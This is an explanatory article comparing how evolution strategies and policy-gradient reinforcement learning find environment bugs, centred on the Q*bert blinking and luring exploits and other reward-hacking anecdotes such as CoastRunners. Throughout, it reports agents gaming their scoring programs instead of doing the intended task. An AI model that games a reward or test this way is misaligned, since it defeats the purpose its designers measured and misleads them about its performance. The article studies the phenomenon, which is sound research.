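# How evolutionary search and policy-gradient training find bugs in their environments

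## Environment bugs and the two kinds of search

Many machine-learning systems learn by trial and error inside a program that scores them, such as a video game or a physics simulator that measures how far a robot has walked. An *environment bug* is a flaw in the game, simulator or scoring program that lets a behaviour earn reward the designers did not intend. A system guided only by the score can settle on such a behaviour. The best-known example comes from the Atari game Q\*bert, where an evolutionary method found a previously unknown bug and used it to score nearly a million points. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes it among 32 surprises reported by researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection.

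Evolutionary search makes random changes to candidate programs and builds on those that score best. Policy-gradient training lets one program try varied actions and makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Both methods can exploit a bug in the environment, but it is harder than the anecdotes suggest to establish whether one is more likely to do so, and why.

The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to its next action. In the Pong example from OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), the policy takes the pixels of the screen and computes the probability of moving the paddle up, down or not at all. An *episode* is one run of the policy in its environment from start to end (in Pong, one game), and its total reward is the *return*. Training adjusts the network's parameters, about a million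 numbers in OpenAI's typical case, to increase the return. An *exploit* is a behaviour that earns reward through an environment bug or a badly specified reward. *Reward hacking* is the wider term for scoring well on the measured reward while failing the intended task, and it includes exploiting environment bugs.

### Bad rewards, bugs and legitimate surprises

The boat-racing game CoastRunners is the standard example of a badly chosen reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes training an agent on the game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around it, and the researchers had assumed that the score would still reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent drove in circles in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared.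 It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Nothing in the account points to a bug in the game's code.

Later retellings have changed some details of the case. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward for steps on the way to a goal, whereas OpenAI describes them as the game's own score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, wrongly presents CoastRunners as an Atari game. More important for a comparison of methods, OpenAI does not name the learning algorithm, so the case is evidence about reinforcement learning in general and cannot be credited to policy gradients in particular.

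Evolutionary methods also exploit badly designed rewards. Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve to walk or slither. According to Lehman and colleagues, he instead got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to extend the fall. The simulated gravity worked correctly, but the speed measure rewarded falling, so Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring its motion.

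A reward can be sensible even when the code has a bug. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class tournament at UT Austin in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved network that encoded moves in a way that let it name squares enormously far away. Opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Winning was the right thing to reward, but a flaw in how the other programs stored the board let the network win without having to play well.

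Some results surprise the experimenter just as much but exploit no bug. The Go program AlphaGo won its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Players are taught to make that move only on the third or fourth line. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues simulated a six-legged robot and searched for its fastest gait at every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could exist for the combination in which no foot ever did, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this result under unexpected but valid solutions.

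Dharna and colleagues distinguish a bad reward from a bug by asking whether the designer would have to repair the reward or the environment, and they concede that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy". Their best illustration is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of a small army. Jakob Foerster told them that in the first experiments without shaping rewards, the scores rose as hoped. When the team looked at the play, they saw that the units were running out of the area in which the agents had control, and the game's fairly competent built-in AI was then taking over the fighting. The benchmark's developers changed the boundary logic, so the case counted as an environmental weakness. Dharna and colleagues note that if the developers had instead subtracted reward for the handover, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw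 in the reward.

The line between a bug and a legitimate surprise is also unclear. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the rule that ends a simulated humanoid's episode when its torso drops too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an environmental weakness and call it an exploit similar to the elbow-walking robot, whose gait the 2018 collection had listed as valid. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both collections. Krakovna and colleagues say that such solutions lie on a spectrum and that there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

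A rough test that still sorts most cases is whether the code did what its programmer meant it to do. It apparently did in CoastRunners, but not in the tic-tac-toe tournament. This distinction makes no difference to a training algorithm, which has no access to anyone's intentions, but it often corresponds to how hard the behaviour is to find. The boat in CoastRunners earns points for its first target, long before it has learned to circle, so it can learn the loop gradually by increasing its score. A bug may give no reward until the last step of one particular sequence of actions. Such bugs are the most likely to reveal a difference between two search methods.

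### One training step of each method

Policy-gradient training explores by *action noise*. The network assigns a probability to each available action, and at every step the program draws one action at random from those probabilities. When the episode is over, the update makes the chosen actions more likely if the return was good and less likely if it was poor. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic form and named it REINFORCE. For a whole episode of *T* steps it reads, in present-day notation:

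$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, α is the learning rate (the size of the step) and *R* is the return. The term π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action *a* in situation *s*, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. The baseline *b* is commonly a running average of earlier returns. If an agent usually scores about 300 points and one episode brings 1,000 because the agent hit a bug, then *R* − *b* is about 700. The update pushes up the probability of every action in that episode, including irrelevant ones, and each push is scaled by that difference. The pushes on irrelevant actions cancel out only over many episodes. Williams proved that, on average, the update does not point downhill on expected reward, and that with one fixed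 learning rate it follows the gradient exactly. The proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the action just drawn, but it provides no basis for choosing among the permitted baselines.

An evolution strategy (ES) explores by *parameter noise*. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, state the loop in three lines. The program draws *n* vectors of Gaussian noise, one for each of *n* copies of the network. It adds each vector to its copy's parameters and runs that copy for an episode with the altered parameters held fixed. Then it moves the original parameters towards the noise that went with high returns:

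$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

In this formula, ε is a copy's noise vector, *F* is its return and σ is the scale of the noise. OpenAI describes the setup as a million numbers going in and one number coming out. The short program in its post first subtracts the copies' average return from each return and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose that 99 of 100 copies score 300 and the last one hits a bug and scores 1,000. That copy's noise gets a weight of about 10, and each of the others gets about −0.1, so the centre moves towards the copy that hit the bug but does not reach it. The program then discards all 100 copies and draws new ones around the new centre.

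The updates used by evolution strategies (ES) and REINFORCE are closely related. Salimans and colleagues write both gradients as a return multiplied by the gradient of a log-probability, where the probability is that of the actions in REINFORCE and of a parameter vector in ES. As OpenAI points out, an ES is REINFORCE applied to an agent whose only action is to emit a complete set of parameters. In practice, the two methods differ in where the randomness enters and how much of the episode the update uses. ES uses only the total return, while REINFORCE also uses the record of which action followed which observation.

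### The relatives on each side

Evolutionary methods differ greatly in how they handle a lucky candidate. A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of separate candidates, copies the best and mutates the copies. Many versions also use *elitism*, copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, so a network that has hit a bug can survive without mutation. An evolution strategy (ES) keeps only a single centre, so no individual candidate survives this way. OpenAI warns that ES has very little to do with biological evolution and is better thought of as black-box optimization.

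*Quality diversity* keeps a wider range of candidates than the genetic algorithm does. It searches for the best candidate of each of many behavioural types and stores them all in an *archive* from which the search can continue. The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the range of possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate found for each. Cully and colleagues used it for their six-legged robot, and the elbow-walker filled the cell for a gait with no foot contact. A search for the single fastest gait could have discarded the elbow-walker unless it was the fastest.

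PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a policy-gradient method that modifies REINFORCE by limiting how much the policy gains from moving its action probabilities far from those that produced the data. It usually adds a second network that predicts returns, which provides a better baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which developers use to train language models, omits the second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. In that setting, the actions are tokens, the word-pieces a language model emits one at a time, and an episode can be a single answer. Like REINFORCE, both methods sample actions and raise the probability of those followed by above-average return.

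DQN, the deep Q-network that brought reinforcement learning to Atari games, is neither an evolutionary search nor a policy-gradient method. Its network predicts the future reward from each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one, so there are no action probabilities for an update to raise or lower. DQN can also learn from individual actions without waiting for the episode to end. The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* contrasts this kind of learning with evolutionary search, which evaluates the policy as a whole. Salimans and colleagues name Q-learning, the method behind DQN, and policy gradients as separate techniques.

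"Evolution versus reinforcement learning" is a looser comparison than "evolution versus policy gradient" because reinforcement learning also includes value-based methods such as DQN. An experiment comparing a genetic algorithm with DQN is therefore weak evidence about PPO, which is a policy-gradient method. "Reinforcement learning" can also mean a problem rather than a group of methods, and an evolution strategy (ES) that learns Pong from its score is solving that problem.

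### What an experiment can measure

If the two methods differ on a given bug, they must differ in at least one of three ways. One is the chance of sampling the exploit at all. If a policy has probability *p* of triggering a bug in any one episode, then *N* independent episodes trigger it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a bug that turns up once in 100,000 episodes, 100,000 episodes give about a 63 percent chance. Training changes the policy and so changes *p*, but the formula still shows that a fair comparison needs equal amounts of play, which equal computing time does not guarantee. In experiments by Salimans and colleagues, evolution strategies (ES) needed between three and ten times as much data as A3C, a policy-gradient method, to match its final performance on most Atari games. If ES finds more bugs with that much more data, the reason may only be that it played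 more.

After a policy first triggers a bug, an experimenter can measure how the resulting update changes the chance of triggering it again. This requires saving the policy before and after the update, running both for many episodes and counting how often each triggers the bug. For a genetic algorithm or an archive, the equivalent measure is how many descendants of the candidate that first triggered the bug still trigger it some generations later.

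The last measurement is whether the exploit survives in the final policy, which requires running the finished network on fresh episodes, preferably with different random starts. A final score cannot replace the other two measurements, because a method that never found the bug can finish with the same score as one that found it and lost it again. The published anecdotes record exploits that somebody noticed, which favours those that lasted, and Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. Such anecdotes can prove that a method is able to find and keep an exploit, but without a count of the runs that found no exploit, they cannot give a rate for either family of methods.

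## The Q*bert experiment and the settings that made its bug reachable

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies give chase. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and changing every cube completes the level. Researchers use the Atari 2600 home console version, a port (a rewrite for different hardware) of the arcade original. It is one of more than 60 games in the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator that lets a program play Atari games and read their scores.

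Salimans and colleagues showed in 2017 that an evolution strategy (ES) could learn Atari games. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found the bug by accident while testing, in *Back to Basics*, whether that success depended on OpenAI's particular algorithm. They compared it with a much simpler ES from the 1970s, which they call canonical ES.

### The training runs

In each round, canonical ES scores 798 noisy copies of the current network, keeps the noise vectors of the best 50 and moves the network by their weighted average, with the most weight on the best. OpenAI's version uses all the copies and passes the result to a more elaborate optimizer. Both versions use the scores only to rank the copies, so the top copy gets the same weight whether it beats the runner-up by one point or by a million.

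The network has about 1.7 million parameters. It takes the last four screens as input, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and has one output for each joystick action. On most games it makes a decision every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats the chosen action in between. An episode lasts at most 25,000 decisions, or 100,000 frames.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on eight games: Alien, BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each method had three runs per game, and each run used 400 processors for ten hours. One processor tested the current network while the other 399 ran two copies each, for a total of 798. The team calls this the "5 hours" setting because 800 processors would have needed about half the time. It also saved an earlier network from each run, after two hours or a billion frames of play, whichever came first, and calls that the "1 hour" setting.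 For the final scores, each network played 30 episodes, each starting with up to 30 idle moves to vary the starting conditions.

### Luring the enemy and blinking platforms

Canonical ES found two exploits in Q\*bert. In the luring exploit, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits for an enemy, a purple spring called Coily, to come right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, the agent gets points for killing it, and the cycle repeats.

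The published accounts differ on why the agent can keep doing this. In the first version of their paper, from February 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the jump costs a life and that killing the enemy earns enough points to win one back. They corrected this in the conference version, writing that for an unknown reason the game does not count the jump as a lost life, and that the bug "turned out to be a known bug". Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, give the corrected explanation. Players also knew the trick. In mckafka99's forum thread *qbert infinite points* (2018), a player called FujiSkunk described luring Coily onto the top cube while jumping off it, and wrote that the death does not count and that the trick works every time.

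The experiment became famous for the blinking exploit. The agent completes the first level in a particular sequence of moves, but the game does not go on to the next level. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the agent hops about, apparently at random, while the score climbs to nearly a million within the episode limit. Lehman and colleagues add that the game's own counter rolls over after 99,999, which happens many times in such an episode. They also report that the original developers of Q\*bert did not know about the bug, but note that those developers had made a different version of the game.

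The best-known comment on the bug came from Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version, not the Atari 2600 port. In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Davis said that he was not familiar with the ported code. He thought the behaviour did not look right, and he did not expect to see it in the arcade version. His comment supports the view that the behaviour is a bug, but does not explain what causes it on the Atari 2600.

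The bug is in the game itself, although some players at first suspected the emulator. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the behaviour has since been reproduced on an original console, and a player called gsampson35 described doing so in mckafka99's thread. He followed the agent's pattern of moves, paused for a split second when the level ended, then moved, and found that he could reach only the bottom two rows.

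The luring exploit was already known, and two players said they had seen the blinking bug before, although the BBC reported that no human player was believed to have found the tricks. FujiSkunk wrote that he had triggered the bug several times in earlier years by pulling on the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, but had always died before he could use it and had not noticed the extra points. In LS650's forum thread *ai beats qbert in all new way* (2018), another player recalled seeing the blinking mode once on a real console. Both players posted these memories after the story broke, so they are weak evidence. If they are accurate, canonical ES added a way to trigger the bug and then survive long enough to collect the points.

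In 2020, a player called ChildOfCv proposed a cause in the same thread after studying the game's use of memory. The timer that counts down the end-of-level bonus sits in memory directly after a list of the horizontal positions of falling objects. Coily sometimes advances two squares at once because of a separate bug. If he does so just as the level ends, with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily directly above, he could land in a row that does not exist. The game would then keep writing Coily's horizontal position over the timer, so the countdown would never reach zero and the level would never end. ChildOfCv had not tested this theory, but it agrees with FujiSkunk's recollection that Coily had to be on the board. It would also explain why the bug is so hard to find, because an agent gets no extra reward for meeting only some of the conditions.

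### What three runs can support

In the main comparison, only one of the six full-length runs on Q\*bert has a score that can't be explained without the blinking bug. The table lists each network's average score over its 30 test episodes, sorted within each column.

| Run | Canonical ES, "1 hour" | OpenAI-style ES, "1 hour" | Canonical ES, "5 hours" | OpenAI-style ES, "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
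| Best | 8,000 | 8,275 | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 6,625 | 1,400 | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,850 | 1,250 | 5,137 | 4,300 |

Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the network triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 evaluations, all with the same weights but different starting conditions, and scored low in the other 22, so the average of 263,242 does not describe a typical episode. Eight episodes at 970,000 points and 22 at 6,500 would average about 263,000, with a standard deviation of about 433,000, which matches the 433,050 in the paper. The conference version leaves out the count of 22 failures, so someone who reads only that version could easily mistake the average for consistently very high scores.

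Canonical ES found the bug in one of three runs, which is too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percent to 91 percent. OpenAI's version did not find the bug in any of its three runs, but that does not show that it is worse at finding it. A method that finds the bug in a third of its runs on average would still miss it in all three about 30 percent of the time. The 30 test episodes do not make the estimate more precise, because they all test the same trained network and measure only how reliably that network triggers the bug.

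The team also trained three canonical ES runs at each of five other settings for the number of copies kept, from 10 to 400, bringing the total number of canonical runs on Q\*bert to 18. The paper's text does not report how many of them found either exploit, or which run found the luring exploit. A count of successes over all 18 would give a better estimate of the rate than the three runs in the table.

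The bug also took a lot of play to find. None of the canonical networks saved at the "1 hour" point scored above 8,000, so the blinking exploit became part of the policy only in the longer stretch of training that followed. Deep reinforcement learning studies on Atari commonly stop at 200 million frames, whereas the "1 hour" point alone allowed up to a billion, so a comparison with those studies would not be based on equal amounts of play.

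The experiment included no policy-gradient method. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe OpenAI's ES as equivalent to a policy-gradient algorithm, but it explores by adding noise to the policy's parameters, as canonical ES does. The table therefore compares two evolution strategies and cannot show how REINFORCE or PPO would have done on the same game.

Results on the other games also suggest that canonical ES is not generally good at finding unusual behaviour. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs of both methods learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right. The agent did not surface when its oxygen ran low, and soon died. The best canonical run averaged 2,850 points, compared with about 42,000 for the commonly used human baseline. In the racing game Enduro, most runs kept the car in the middle of the road and accelerated, bouncing back whenever they hit a rival. The best canonical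 score was 87, against a human baseline of about 861. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe both behaviours as local optima that are easy to reach and score much better than random play, and believe that ES has difficulty escaping from them.

### How the settings differ from usual practice

The two families of methods usually run under different rules on Atari, and several of those rules affect whether an agent can find or profit from a bug. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) describe the usual rules and their effects. When they retrained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, under stricter standards, its median score fell from 4.20 percent of the human world record to 2.61 percent. That drop is about as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal rules. Settings that change ordinary scores this much could easily determine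 whether an agent exploits a bug.

**Reward clipping.** Deep reinforcement learning programs on Atari usually clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so that the same learning settings work for games with different point scales. The agent then prefers many small rewards to one large one. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in Bowling, the agent learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they credit this for some of their agents' behaviour, such as their best Space Invaders agent hitting the high-value mothership every time it appeared.

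Clipping would weaken the luring exploit most. Killing Coily would earn a reward of 1, the same as changing a cube, however many points the game gives for it. Each kill takes several moves to set up, so the loop might no longer earn more than ordinary play. The blinking exploit would earn less but would probably remain the best strategy. It scores nearly a million points over 25,000 decisions, or about 40 points per decision, and clipping would cap the total at 25,000. The steady scores in the table are all multiples of 25. If that is the smallest award in the game, the network that scored 12,775 collected at most 511 rewards. The blinking exploit would collect 2,500 even if its points arrived at only one decision in ten.

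Many deep reinforcement learning programs, including the original DQN and Rainbow, end a training episode when the agent loses its first life, even though they test it on full games. Toromanoff and colleagues call this an unfair use of knowledge about the game, because it helps the agent learn to avoid dying. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue so that the search could find strategies that span several lives.

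If the agent loses a life by jumping and then earns it back, the usual rule of ending an episode when a life is lost would stop the episode at the first jump and hide the luring exploit. According to the corrected account, the game does not count the jump as a death, so the rule would not end the episode. Readers who know only the first version of the paper would therefore overestimate how much this setting matters.

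The usual rule may have been more likely to prevent the blinking exploit. In LS650's thread, a player who had watched the video described the agent jumping off the bottom row three times in quick succession and finishing the level on its last life. If the agent needed those deaths to get the timing right, the rule would have blocked this route to the bug, though not necessarily every route. One player suspected that being on the last life helped cause the glitch, but FujiSkunk, who remembered triggering it himself, thought the number of lives was irrelevant.

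Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, shows more clearly how this setting can decide whether an agent meets a bug. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes an exploration method called Go-Explore. One version of it learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. The emulated game has a bug that stops an agent on its last life from reaching the next level, so sacrificing lives exposed the agent to it. The researchers ended that version's episodes at the first death, and the bug no longer affected it. This bug reduced the agent's reward, but the same rule would also keep an agent from finding a bug that increases reward and appears only on a later life.

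**Discounting.** Most deep reinforcement learning methods give distant rewards less weight than immediate ones. A reward *k* decisions away is multiplied by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is often set to 0.99. ES uses the undiscounted total score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list this as one of its advantages, since there is no discount factor to tune and ES can still optimize for distant rewards.

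With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady stream of points is worth about 100 times the points scored per decision, however long it lasts. Without discounting, that multiple can reach 25,000 in one episode. Discounting therefore reduces the apparent value of both loops by a factor of up to 250. But a loop that scores more per decision than ordinary play still has the higher discounted value, so exploiting it remains worthwhile.

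The delay before the points begin matters more for the blinking exploit. Knight reports in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* that the strange behaviour starts about 20 seconds into the video. If the video shows the episode from the start at normal speed, that is about 300 decisions, and a reward that far away is discounted to about 5 percent of its value. An agent at the start of the level would have little reason to prepare for it. The luring exploit has no such delay, because the agent can repeat a short cycle and is rewarded each time. Discounting is also optional in policy-gradient training, and the basic form of REINFORCE doesn't use it.

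The Freiburg limit of 100,000 frames per episode, or nearly 28 minutes of play, was not unusual. Toromanoff and colleagues report that most of the recent work on Atari used 30 minutes. An influential set of recommendations from 2018 used only five minutes, or 18,000 frames. Under that limit, both loops would earn roughly a fifth as much, but the blinking exploit would still bring in something like 180,000 points, enough to reveal the bug.

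An episode limit can still greatly affect a paper's reported score. In *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018), a value-based agent scored 3.24 million on the game Atlantis, and relaxing the limit raised this to 62 million. The very long episode also filled half of the agent's memory of past play with situations from late in the game, and the agent lost some of its skill at the beginning. An endless exploit could do similar harm to this kind of agent if the agent forgot how to reach it.

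The two studies differ more clearly in how they handled the limit on episode length: Salimans and colleagues adjusted it during training, whereas Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept it fixed. Salimans and colleagues had reported 147.5 points on Q\*bert, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues' version of the same method scored between 1,250 and 8,275 at the comparable "1 hour" point. Chrabaszcz and colleagues believe that the fixed limit is the main reason for such differences, because from the start of training it favours policies that do well over long episodes. Both exploits earn points in proportion to how long the agent keeps going, so the fixed limit would favour them too.

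The Freiburg networks always took the action with the highest output, and the Atari emulator has no randomness, so a network could replay a memorized sequence of actions exactly. The Q\*bert results suggest that this happened, because nine of the twelve networks in the table each got exactly the same score in all 30 test episodes, even though the episodes started with a random number of idle moves.

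Agents that explore through random actions cannot rely on an exact replay during training. If the blinking exploit takes 300 decisions to set up and 1 percent of the agent's actions are random, the chance of making all 300 without a random one is about 5 percent. The true chance of success is probably higher, since some stray actions would do no harm, but random actions clearly make long exact sequences less reliable. The 2018 recommendations go further and make the emulator repeat the agent's previous action with a probability of 25 percent. Toromanoff and colleagues note that this drastically affects algorithms that exploit the emulator's determinism and does not hurt those that learn more robust policies. Of the usual settings, random actions are the most likely to hide the blinking exploit. They should interfere less with the luring exploit, because an agent that loses a life or spoils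 an attempt through a stray move can try again with the next enemy as long as it has a life left.

**Score rollover.** The scoring program sometimes mishandles scores larger than the game was built for. Toromanoff and colleagues found that when the score in Asterix passed a million, the emulator gave the agent a reward of minus one million. Their agent was playing almost perfectly, yet its reported scores varied at random between zero and a million. They found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and *First return, then explore* describes patching it in Montezuma's Revenge. Q\*bert's counter also rolled over many times, but the agent cannot have lost its points each time, because its reported scores were nearly a million. If Q\*bert had had the same fault as Asterix, the blinking exploit would have gained almost nothing in the long run.

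These settings can all be changed without changing the search method. A researcher could train PPO on full games with unclipped rewards, or run ES with clipped rewards and random actions. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran neither control, so their result cannot separate the effect of evolutionary search from the effect of the settings.

### High scores from gradient-trained agents

The score of one gradient-trained agent suggests that the usual settings are less decisive than they might seem. Lehman and colleagues say that the blinking exploit raised the best score on Q\*bert from around 24,000 to nearly a million, but that baseline was already out of date. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), which appeared four months before the Freiburg paper, reports a score of 572,510 on Q\*bert for an agent called QR-DQN. That is more than twice the best Freiburg network's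 average, but less than that network scored in its successful episodes.

QR-DQN learns by gradient descent but, like the DQN it extends, is a value-based method. The researchers trained it with the original DQN procedure, which ends each training episode when the agent first loses a life. They tested versions from throughout training on 500,000 frames each and reported the score of the best one. If episodes ran for the usual 30 minutes, 500,000 frames would cover fewer than five full-length episodes, so one or two very high scores could have dominated the average.

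The researchers do not say how the agent earned its points. If it used the blinking bug, the usual settings did not prevent a gradient-trained agent from finding it. If it played the game as intended, a score in the hundreds of thousands does not require a bug. Toromanoff and colleagues list a human world record of 2.4 million, so people can reach very high scores too, although record attempts on Atari games typically take several hours. Either way, the agent's score weakens any argument that evolution could reach this range on Q\*bert but gradient-based learning could not.

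Several later agents, including the policy-gradient agent IMPALA and the value-based agents R2D2 and Agent57, have also reported scores in the hundreds of thousands on Q\*bert. No one has established whether any of them used the blinking bug. IMPALA is the most interesting of the three to compare with evolution, because a confirmed case would show a policy-gradient method exploiting the same bug. A recording of one high-scoring episode would settle the question, since the bug makes the platforms blink and the level never ends.

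### Earlier score loops in other games

Evolution had found ways to score without end in other Atari games before Q\*bert. In work published in 2014, a group at the University of Texas at Austin evolved networks to play Atari games using four evolutionary algorithms, each with a population of 100 networks over 250 generations. The group stopped every episode at 50,000 frames. In three games, Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull, only that limit kept the final score finite.

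The three loops differ in how clearly they show an environment bug. In Gopher, the agent is exceptionally good at the intended task, protecting its last carrot with reactions so fast that a person would struggle to keep them up for long. In Krull, the agent wins an extra life in one part of the game, loses it in the next, then repeats the cycle. The University of Texas at Austin group considers this a likely design flaw, because most Atari games give extra lives only at increasingly high scores. The Elevator Action loop is the most likely to involve a real bug. While the agent repeats a sequence of jumps and ducks, enemy bullets sometimes touch it and the death animation begins, but the character does not die.

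Gradient-trained agents later got stuck in loops in two of the same games, Elevator Action and Krull. Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow and an improved version of it on full games, with no signal for lost lives and an episode limit of 100 hours. In Bank Heist, the agent learned that a bonus reappears whenever it changes level, and it spent the rest of each episode collecting the same bonus. They observed very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. Their descriptions aren't detailed enough to show that the loops in Elevator Action and Krull were the ones evolution had found. They regard the loops as failures because the agent collected a small, steady reward and never reached a good score.

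The agent loses a life in every cycle of the Krull loop that evolution found, so an agent whose training episodes end at the first death could never learn to repeat it. Toromanoff and colleagues had stopped ending episodes at the first death before they saw their agents loop in Krull. Their agents were value-based rather than policy-gradient, but the result shows that evolutionary search is not the only method that finds endless score loops on Atari.

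## Noise in the parameters and noise in the actions

A bug's reward cannot guide an agent's training until the agent has triggered the bug once, so the agent must first find it by chance. Policy-gradient training randomly varies the agent's actions, while an evolution strategy (ES) randomly varies the parameters of the network that chooses them. Which method finds a bug sooner depends on what the agent must do to trigger it.

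### The two objectives side by side

The return is hard to maximize directly. A tiny change in the parameters can tip the policy from one action to another, so the return can jump, and the training program cannot differentiate through the game's code. Both methods get around this by adding noise and maximizing the average return under that noise:

$$J_{\mathrm{ES}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big]\qquad\qquad J_{\mathrm{PG}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[R(a_1,\dots,a_T)\big]$$

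The ES objective (left) is the average return of networks whose parameters are drawn from a Gaussian centered on θ, while the policy-gradient objective (right) is the average return of a single network that samples its actions.

One identity gives the gradient of both. Suppose a method draws something at random, *x*, with probability density *p*(*x*), and then receives the return *f*(*x*). The gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*, so

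$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)]=\int f(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)\,dx=\int f(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

Only the probability needs a derivative, so jumps in the return do no harm.

In ES, *x* is the perturbed parameter vector θ + σε. The log-density of a Gaussian centred on θ is −‖*x* − θ‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (*x* − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Substituting this into the identity gives

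$$\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{ES}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

and replacing the expectation with an average over *n* copies gives the ES update.

In policy-gradient training, *x* is the whole sequence of situations and actions in an episode. Its probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the game's responses, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The game's responses to a given action do not depend on θ, so their terms drop out:

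$$\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{PG}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is REINFORCE without a baseline. ES applies the same method to a distribution over parameters, with one random draw per episode instead of *T*.

That difference changes what an agent does within an episode. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, note that an agent with action noise may act differently each time it meets the same situation. A perturbed network without action noise makes the same choice every time. According to Salimans and colleagues, policy-gradient agents often begin training by jittering on the spot for a long time. A perturbed network may instead hold down the left arrow for a while, which is more likely to make something happen in a game.

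### Twenty unusual moves in a row

The difference can be large. Suppose, for example, that a bug appears only if the agent takes an unusual action, such as pushing against a wall, on 20 consecutive steps. If the policy gives that action a probability of 5 percent at each step, action noise produces the full sequence with probability 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. Even if the sequence could begin at any of the 25,000 decisions in a long Atari episode, the chance per episode would still be below 10⁻²¹.

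Now suppose that one parameter perturbation in 1,000 makes pushing against the wall the preferred action in all 20 situations. A population of 798 copies, the number Chrabaszcz and colleagues used on Q\*bert, would produce the sequence about 0.8 times per generation. The chance that at least one copy produces it in a given generation would be about 55 percent.

The conclusion of this example depends mostly on the one-in-1,000 figure. That figure is plausible when the network represents the 20 situations similarly and they call for the same action, because one change to the shared weights can then affect all of them. If each step called for a different unusual action, a single perturbation would have to change many choices in different directions, and its chance of success could also be negligible.

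The example also leaves out what an agent with action noise could learn before it completes the sequence. If the game gave a small reward for each push, policy-gradient training could raise the probability of pushing long before the agent completed the sequence. At 50 percent per step, the full sequence would occur about once in a million attempts, and at 90 percent it would occur in 12 percent of them. The gap between the two kinds of noise is therefore this large only for bugs that give no reward until the end.

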